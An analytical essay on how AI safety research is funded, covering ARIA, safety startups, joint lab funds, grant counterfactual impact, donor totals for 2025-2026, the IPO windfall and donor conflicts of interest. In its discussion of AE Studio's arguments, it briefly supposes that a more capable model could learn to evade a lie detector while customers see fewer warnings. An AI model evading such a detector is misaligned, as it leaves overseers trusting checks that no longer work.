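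ARIA now has an open call for teams that want to build secure software with proofs that a computer can check. It accepts universities, companies and nonprofits, and asks them to work in eight-week cycles while a separate team tries to break what they build. The whole programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

Stopping early was probably better than spending £18 million on work that ARIA no longer thought necessary. But the episode also shows a risk of depending on one large public programme, whose priorities can change after a team has spent months planning an organisation, recruiting staff and finding other donors. The decision also rested on a forecast. If companies develop the expected capabilities but don't use them to produce safety guarantees, somebody will still have to do that work.

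### Companies that sell safety

A company can try to make safety research profitable. In *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, the consulting firm AE Studio argues that such companies could attract investors who would never donate to a nonprofit. Investors might pay for many risky experiments in the hope that one would be very profitable. Customers would also show a company fairly quickly whether its product was useful, and a company that depended on revenue would have reason to spend carefully.

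AE Studio expects organisations that support alignment researchers, for example by providing services, to make better decisions if they live on revenue than if they are "spending other people's money". This is its strongest claim about spending, and it is narrower than the title suggests because it excludes organisations that work on alignment directly. AE Studio hopes that researchers working directly on alignment will have plenty of resources, and accepts that governments or philanthropists may sometimes need to subsidise public goods.

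A specialist company can sometimes overcome free-riding among AI developers. In the earlier example, each of five companies would gain $5 million from a $10 million project, so none would pay for it alone. A start-up could do the project and sell the result to all five for $3 million each. It would make a $5 million profit, and each customer would have a net gain of $2 million.

A start-up can fund safety research by selling the results only if companies that don't pay can't use them. It could sell a monitoring service, but it would have as much trouble as a large company charging for a discovery about training methods. Customers also have to want the results, which rules out studies that would hurt the customers' own sales.

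Companies can fund this work in different ways. Goodfire, which has an agreement to help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic. AE Studio earned its money from consulting, which it described as "mostly-not-alignment-yet" when it invited people to join. It planned to do more alignment work as demand grew, but until then ordinary customers were in effect subsidising its safety research, much as donors do for a nonprofit.

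Some companies also rely on public money while they look for customers. The start-up HASH leads one of the teams that ARIA funds. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the process and is now testing possible products with industrial partners. The Foresight Institute also accepts applications from for-profit companies, but asks them to explain why they need a grant.

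AE Studio discusses the worry that companies will work on whatever helps with today's AI, even if it would fail on more capable systems. A customer who buys a jailbreak filter wants it to stop this year's attacks. AE Studio gives three replies:

- improving today's poor methods is worthwhile in itself;
- if a method breaks down on better models, researchers can probably detect this and use it as evidence;
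- repeated improvements may turn a method that doesn't last into one that does.

The second reply works well for a filter, because people can see when an attack gets through, but it is less reassuring for a lie detector. A more capable model might learn to evade the detector. Customers would then see fewer warnings, think the product had improved, and perhaps keep paying for it as it became less useful.

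Revenue does not guarantee that a company will spend enough on safety. OpenAI had customers and investors when it failed to give its safety team the resources it had promised, a failure that AE Studio cites as a reason to start more companies. A start-up whose only product is safety would have fewer competing uses for its money, but its investors might still prefer a product that sells next year to research that may take ten years. AE Studio recognises this and wants to build a community of investors who are willing to wait.

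### Joint funding by the labs

AI companies can also put money into a common fund and let somebody else choose the projects. When the Frontier Model Forum announced its AI Safety Fund in October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors had committed just over $10 million. The fund was mainly meant to help independent researchers develop better ways to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, including by attacking the models.

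At $400,000 each, $10 million would pay for 25 studies like the one with ten training runs. But $10 million is a small amount for a large organisation. FAR.AI received commitments of three times as much in 2025.

Testing is well suited to a joint fund because every developer can use a better test, and a company can more easily defend its results if it did not invent the test. Companies may be less willing to jointly fund research that could hurt them all, such as a study of how chatbots manipulate their users. A fund can reduce this problem by letting independent experts make the final decision on which projects to support, but the companies can still stop contributing.

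The Alignment Project is partly a joint industry fund too, but a government institute selects the projects. This protects the selection better than a fund run by the companies' own association would. But no one has to contribute. Computer Weekly doesn't list Google or Meta among the backers, and both can use whatever the researchers publish.

A common fund also cannot give researchers access to a closed model unless the model's developer agrees. The comparison below shows that none of these remedies completely removes that obstacle. The entry for ARIA describes the nonprofit ARIA planned to fund.

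| Remedy | Compute | Money for staff | Coordination | Access to closed models | Lack of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Yes, for successful applicants | No | Partly, through training and support | No | Yes |
| Company credits | For small experiments | No | No | No | For small projects |
| Alignment Project | For some projects | Yes, usually up to £1 million in total | Partly, through advice from the institute | No | Yes |
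| ARIA's planned nonprofit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by agreement | Yes, until the end of 2027 |
| Safety companies | If investors or customers pay | If investors or customers pay | Yes | Sometimes, for work a developer wants | No |
| AI Safety Fund | If the grant is large enough | Yes | Partly, among the funders | Only by agreement | Yes, for subjects the fund supports |
| Independent nonprofits | Yes, if donors pay | Yes, if donors pay | Yes | Only by agreement | Yes, for as long as donors pay |

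## Whether the work is still neglected

The argument's last premise is that funding independent research organisations adds work that nobody would otherwise have done. This was easier to believe when hardly anyone funded AI safety. Donors gave about $9 million in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, 80,000 Hours' guide to grantmaking careers. In 2026, a single funder expects to commit more than a hundred times that amount.

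A problem is neglected if it receives little money and work relative to what it could use well. A problem that gets $1 billion a year could still be neglected if it had good uses for $10 billion, and one that gets $1 million might not be if nobody knew how to spend more usefully. A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it.

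A problem's neglectedness doesn't determine the counterfactual impact of a single grant. A project in a well-funded field can still go unfunded, perhaps because no funder has heard of it, it falls between two funders' programmes, or nobody has had time to read the proposal. A donor in a poorly funded field might pay for the one project that everyone else was also eager to support.

### A five-million-dollar grant

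Suppose a donor is considering a $5 million grant to a project that would produce $50 million of benefit if it started now. If the donor says no, there is a 60% chance that another funder will pay for it a year later and a 40% chance that nobody ever will. The delay would lose a fifth of the benefit, because some results would come too late to affect how companies train their next models. Without the donor, the expected benefit is 0.6 × $40 million, or $24 million. The grant therefore adds $26 million of expected benefit, about half of the $50 million the project would produce.

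In general, the grant adds

V × (1 − p × (1 − d)),

where V is the benefit of starting now, p is the chance that another funder pays later, and d is the share of the benefit lost by waiting. If the project tests an AI model that will be obsolete in a year, d is 1 and the grant adds the full $50 million, however likely the other funder is to pay. If waiting costs nothing, the grant adds only $20 million.

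The other funder also keeps its $5 million if the donor pays first. If it would spend that money on a project worth $20 million, the donor's grant adds another 0.6 × $20 million, or $12 million, which brings the total to $38 million. But if the other funder has no staff free to investigate another project, the money goes unspent and the total remains $26 million.

This can change which project the donor should choose. Suppose a less impressive project would produce $30 million and nobody else would ever support it. It is better than the first project if the other funder would leave its money unspent, but worse if the other funder would spend that money well.

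Donors can only guess at most of these numbers, but they can ask whether other funders have seen a proposal and, if so, why they turned it down. 80,000 Hours warns that a project may still be looking for money because several funders have rejected it for good reasons. It also gives an example where timing seems to have mattered. Coefficient Giving offered seed funding to two researchers who were leaving a major lab to start an organisation. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving said that both had other offers and that a slower decision would probably have meant no grant.

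Early grants can have a large effect because so few people are willing to make them. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students were running as a side project. According to the funder's account, quoted in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026), the programme, now called MATS, grew from five fellows to cohorts of around 100, and it reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Some of them would have entered the field anyway, since the programme selects people who already want to work in it. Even so, the grant probably did much more than $250,000 would do for MATS today.

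Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, makes a stronger claim about organisations such as Redwood Research in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). He said that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", and that government institutes have had trouble keeping their staff. His remarks are a good reason to think that philanthropy as a whole made a difference, but they don't show that an additional donor would make a difference now.

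### How much donors give

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures cover technical research, security, and efforts to bring people into the field. They count money in the year Coefficient promised it, and some grants fund several years of work (Epoch AI's covers three), so the amount of research may grow more slowly than the totals.

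Other accounts put Coefficient's AI safety giving in 2025 at $400 million or more. The published grants from two of its funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general, add up to about $400 million. This sum probably includes some grants that Coefficient's narrower total leaves out. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient gave more than $1 billion in 2025, but that figure covers all causes.

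The table shows what the main funders gave in 2025 and might give in 2026. It draws on public information from August 2026, and many of the figures are rough.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351–400 million | Over $1 billion | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | Over $60 million | About $350 million | Estimate: twice the increase in its published total from January to June |
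| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | None | About $250 million | Estimate: a quarter of the $1 billion it plans to give to all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | About $30 million | About $100 million | Its stated plan, which may include other causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn | About $35 million | $20–40 million | Its stated plan |
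| Lightcone Commons, a new fund with several donors | None | About $20 million | Estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | About $10 million | About $20 million | Estimate |

The 2026 figures add up to nearly $1.8 billion. The true total is probably lower, because funders sometimes give to one another's programmes, which counts the same money twice. Coefficient accounts for more than half of the total, and the three largest funders for about nine-tenths. By comparison, 80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropists had given less than $5 billion to AI safety in total by the middle of 2026.

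AI companies raise much larger sums. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its November 2026 stock market listing and a simultaneous private share sale. That is about 65 times what all the funders in the table might give in a year. Broadcom, one of Anthropic's suppliers, spent about $1 billion on Anthropic shares, roughly what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in all of 2026.

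The comparison is loose, because Anthropic can spend the $117 billion over several years and on anything it likes, including its own safety research. More importantly, whether safety research is neglected depends on how many good projects still need funding, which the gap between the two sums does not measure. If donors had already paid for every good safety project, giving the field more money would achieve little, however much companies were spending on chips.

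Coefficient uses neglectedness to choose between causes. Berger told Smith that Coefficient doesn't spend more on American democracy partly because it is "not as neglected". If money for AI safety keeps growing, the same reasoning will eventually count against giving it more.

### Too few people to spend the money

Many grantmakers say they can no longer spend money as fast as they receive it. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient after two and a half years, estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants full-time. If grants totaled $1 billion a year, each of them would have to find good uses for an average of $17 million to $33 million. Hazell spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it, but even with twice as many grantmakers, each would be responsible for about $8 million to $17 million a year.

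One person who worked at Coefficient regularly saw promising proposals rejected or delayed because nobody had time to assess them. Coefficient also paused its open call for proposals on AI governance, partly so that staff could spend more time looking for projects. 80,000 Hours quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, as saying that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and might direct more than $100 million. Without that person, he said, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

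This shortage may affect small projects most. If a small grant takes nearly as long to investigate as a large one, a funder with plenty of money and little time will prefer large ones. A grantmaker with time for 20 investigations a year can give away $100 million in grants of $5 million, but only $4 million in grants of $200,000. A mathematician who needs two years' salary could therefore find it harder to get funding as the field gets richer. Some funders specialise in small grants. Manifund, a website where donors can back individual projects, made 234 grants totalling about $6 million in 2025.

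There also seem to be too few people to start and lead new organisations. Hazell thinks founding ambitious organisations is probably even more neglected than grantmaking. Resolution has acknowledged a shortage of experienced researchers to lead such organisations, and Coefficient Giving says it sees more promising projects than people to work on them.

Most of these claims come from people who are trying to recruit. Hazell and 80,000 Hours both wanted readers to become grantmakers, and 80,000 Hours gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. But a funder has little reason to falsely claim that its own money is going unspent, and the claims are specific enough to be plausible. They don't mean that money is easy to get, since Coefficient still turns down good proposals.

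Someone with $5 million to give should think about who will decide how to spend it. If the money goes to a funder that has more than its staff can handle, it may do little for a year or two. A donor who knows the research well enough to find and judge a project that nobody else has noticed can do more with the same sum. Much of that donor's contribution is time and expertise, which are scarcer than money.

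### Faster grants and new founders

Coefficient Giving is now making larger grants more quickly. By August 2026, most of the grants over $20 million it had ever made for global catastrophic risks were from that year. Its stated reasons are that very powerful AI may arrive within a few years and that new donors may soon bring much more money. An organisation needs time to hire and plan, so a grant now could prepare it to use a larger one in two years.

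Whether faster approval is worthwhile depends on what is scarce. If a careful process approves ten projects a year and eight succeed, while a faster one approves 25 and 15 succeed, the faster process produces seven more successes and eight more failures. This is a good trade if failure wastes only money and there is plenty of it. But if experienced researchers are scarce, the failures matter more. With ten researchers on each project, the faster process uses 250 of them instead of 100, or about 17 per success instead of 12 or 13.

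Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, is cautious about how quickly the new money can do good. He told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" (KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Neither his warning nor the example above shows that Coefficient's decisions have got worse. It may take several years to find out how the recent grants turned out.

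Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind* in 2026 to find more founders. The programme includes a public call for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives, talent scouts, rewards for referring successful founders, and workshops and pitch days with other organisations. Coefficient compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which have institutions that investigate accidents, regulate trials or audit companies. It is looking for entrepreneurs who want to provide social benefits that "the markets won't provide on their own". Coefficient's argument is close to the one for independent research organisations, but puts more weight on the shortage of people to run them.

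Coefficient thinks many employees of frontier labs could do more good by starting their own projects. A founder who leaves a product team adds a person to the field, but if the founder leaves a lab's safety team, the new organisation has to do more good than that person was already doing. The lab can hire a replacement, but perhaps not an equally good one. So counting new organisations isn't enough to measure Project Tailwind's contribution.

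Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* questions the whole approach. The magazine thinks the technology industry has a mixed record of turning sudden wealth into good outcomes, and asks whether people are too fixated on finding "talented operators" to absorb the money. It raised both points with Berger and the political theorist Rob Reich, who studies philanthropy's place in a democracy, at a public discussion in July 2026.

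### The money expected from AI companies

The money now available may be small compared with future donations. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. 80,000 Hours cites her estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year. Berger's figure of roughly $40 billion comes from the same model, which assumes that both companies go public and that donors spend 10% of their assets each year.

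These projections cover giving to all causes. A 5% share of $37 billion would give AI safety another $1.85 billion a year, roughly doubling total funding from the 2026 estimate. A 1% share would provide $370 million, about as much as Coefficient committed in August 2026. Some AI workers have other priorities. Fortune (2026) describes informal dinners at AI companies, including OpenAI, where staff discuss factory farming and animal welfare.

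Donors may also spend more slowly than the model assumes. If they spent 5% of their $370 billion each year, they would give $18.5 billion a year instead of $37 billion. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* expects payout rates to be closer to the bottom of the possible range than the top, because that is how very rich people have generally behaved. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom KSL quotes, says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he thinks the dangers and promise of AI might push these donors to spend faster.

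Anthropic met half of the condition about going public when it began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth about $112 billion at the listing price. But many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL. A nonprofit that hired in November because it expected their donations would have to wait at least several months for most of the money.

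Anthropic has also committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval. These shares would be worth about $75 billion at the listing price. Together with the founders' pledges and the company's matching of employees' donations, this commitment brings the shares meant for the public good to roughly 20% of the company, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

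Much of this money may never reach independent safety research. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company does its safety research internally because the work has both public and commercial value. Its examples of uses for the fund are large donations to nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The fund is also a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it would be an awkward source of money for anyone investigating Anthropic.

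The OpenAI Foundation's programmes are similarly broad. The foundation lists "AI resilience" as one of its three initial priorities, and the programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of models. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes $50 million in grants, made in October 2026, to 163 American nonprofits that provide community services, arts and journalism. The same month, the foundation announced a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to help cities use AI in public services. Neither pays for research on making AI safe. By December 2026, the windfall had changed organisations' plans much more than the money they had for safety research.

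### When donors' wealth depends on AI

If the owners of AI companies pay for outside scrutiny of those companies, the scrutiny depends on what the companies are worth. Stan objects that independent scrutiny is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Redwood Research, for example, helped investigate OpenAI's agents with money from Coefficient, which expects some of its future donors to have made their fortunes in AI.

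An organisation might spend $20 million a year and get half of it from donors whose wealth is in AI shares. If those shares lost 80% of their value and the donors cut their giving in proportion, the organisation would lose $8 million a year. It would probably have to lay off researchers, who might be hard to hire back.

This might matter less if the shares fell because AI was disappointing. But if they fell because of a serious accident, funding for independent investigators would collapse just when they were most needed. A long boom would cause a different problem, because organisations could grow quickly on money that might not last.

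Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund makes the connection unusually strong. The board can add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a set baseline. A 50% rise could take the fund's stake from 5% to 7% of the company and increase the fund's value by 110%. If Anthropic's value fell, the fund's value would fall in proportion.

Once donors are free to sell their shares, they can address this by moving the money into other investments before giving it away, or by paying for several years of work in advance. The existing money is also less exposed than Stan's phrase might suggest. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who provide most of Coefficient's funds, made their fortune mainly from Facebook and Asana. Their foundation, Good Ventures, held about $10 billion the previous November, according to Observer. But Coefficient was on track to give away $2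 billion in 2026. If Good Ventures paid for all of that every year and its investments earned nothing, its money would last about five years, so Coefficient's present pace makes more sense if new donors arrive.

The field has lost a major donor before. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a leading supporter of effective altruism until his business collapsed and he went to prison for fraud. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) reports that the movement is still coming to terms with his downfall. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild animal charity, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. But Coefficient still provides more than half of the funding for AI safety.

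Owning shares could also affect what donors want to find out. A donor with $2 billion in an AI company who pays $5 million for an investigation would lose $20 million if the findings reduced the share price by 1%. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* raises this concern about SaferAI, which rates AI companies' approach to safety. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and attends the company's board meetings as an observer. An Anthropic researcher also sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on its rating methods.

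The newsletter acknowledges that three downgrades suggest SaferAI's ratings aren't simply friendly, but it objects to the arrangement itself and to the lack of a published conflict-of-interest policy. It argues that in medicine, an early investor in a drug company who funded an institute to evaluate the company's drug would have to disclose the connection. Disclosure would be an easy improvement in AI safety too, although it wouldn't create any funders without such ties.

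Smith describes Coefficient as popular with Anthropic's executives, but Berger denies that it favours the company. He said that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't have the same personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's employees have not yet become major donors, and his denial would be harder to make if they did.

### Critics of the field's political influence

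Some critics think that AI safety already has too much money. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture, has documented hundreds of groups that support strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. According to Fortune (2025), she argues that much of these groups' money comes from a few donors connected with effective altruism, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. By her count, these donors had given more than $1 billion to efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

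Weiss-Blatt is right that the funding is concentrated, as the 2026 figures show. But who funded a group doesn't show whether it changed anyone's mind, and people have their own reasons to distrust AI, such as fear for their jobs. Some of the money for studying AI risk also pays for research that most of the public will never hear about. Sacks would need evidence that the groups had shifted public opinion, for example from places or periods where they campaigned more.

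A later report from the Bull Moose Project, a political group, gave much larger numbers. It claimed that a network of donors centred on Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion, according to a New York Post article quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, from the technology blog Pixel Envy. Pixel Envy calls this presentation deceptive.

The report's $5.9 billion total probably includes a lot of money for causes unrelated to AI. 80,000 Hours thinks all philanthropists together have ever given less than $5 billion to AI safety, and Coefficient alone has given over $6 billion to a range of causes, many of which, like global health, have nothing to do with AI. The Post gave a much smaller figure, $611 million, for donations to political candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations, but that figure still combines campaign donations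 with money for research.

Coefficient's defenders argue that philanthropy should support work that neither voters nor customers will pay for. According to Observer, Tuna has said that companies have strong incentives to make AI powerful but no comparable incentives to ensure it is used safely. Berger told Smith that you don't necessarily want companies "regulating themselves", and that supporting causes without majority backing is a healthy role for philanthropy. This is a good defence of paying for research that everyone can check and use, but a weaker defence of spending on elections, where one donor's money can count for more than many voters' opinions.

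In *The Flood*, Leicht sympathises with AI safety but worries about how the new money will affect American politics. He thinks it could help politicians take safety seriously. But only a few advocacy groups in Washington are ready to receive large sums, and most of them follow a similar strategy. If employees of AI companies give these groups more than they can use well, he expects opponents to grow suspicious and spend money of their own, which could make politicians avoid the subject.

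Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have created a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI and strengthened the government's AI standards centre. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht thinks this will discourage other politicians from proposing compromises on safety.

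He admits that he liked the draft, that it would probably have failed anyway, and that the groups had reasonable grounds for opposing it. They expected to get a better law later, and some of their allies would never have accepted the loss of state laws. He complains that nobody with comparable resources was trying a different strategy. He wants donors to support a wider range of groups, including some that could work with politicians the present coalition puts off.
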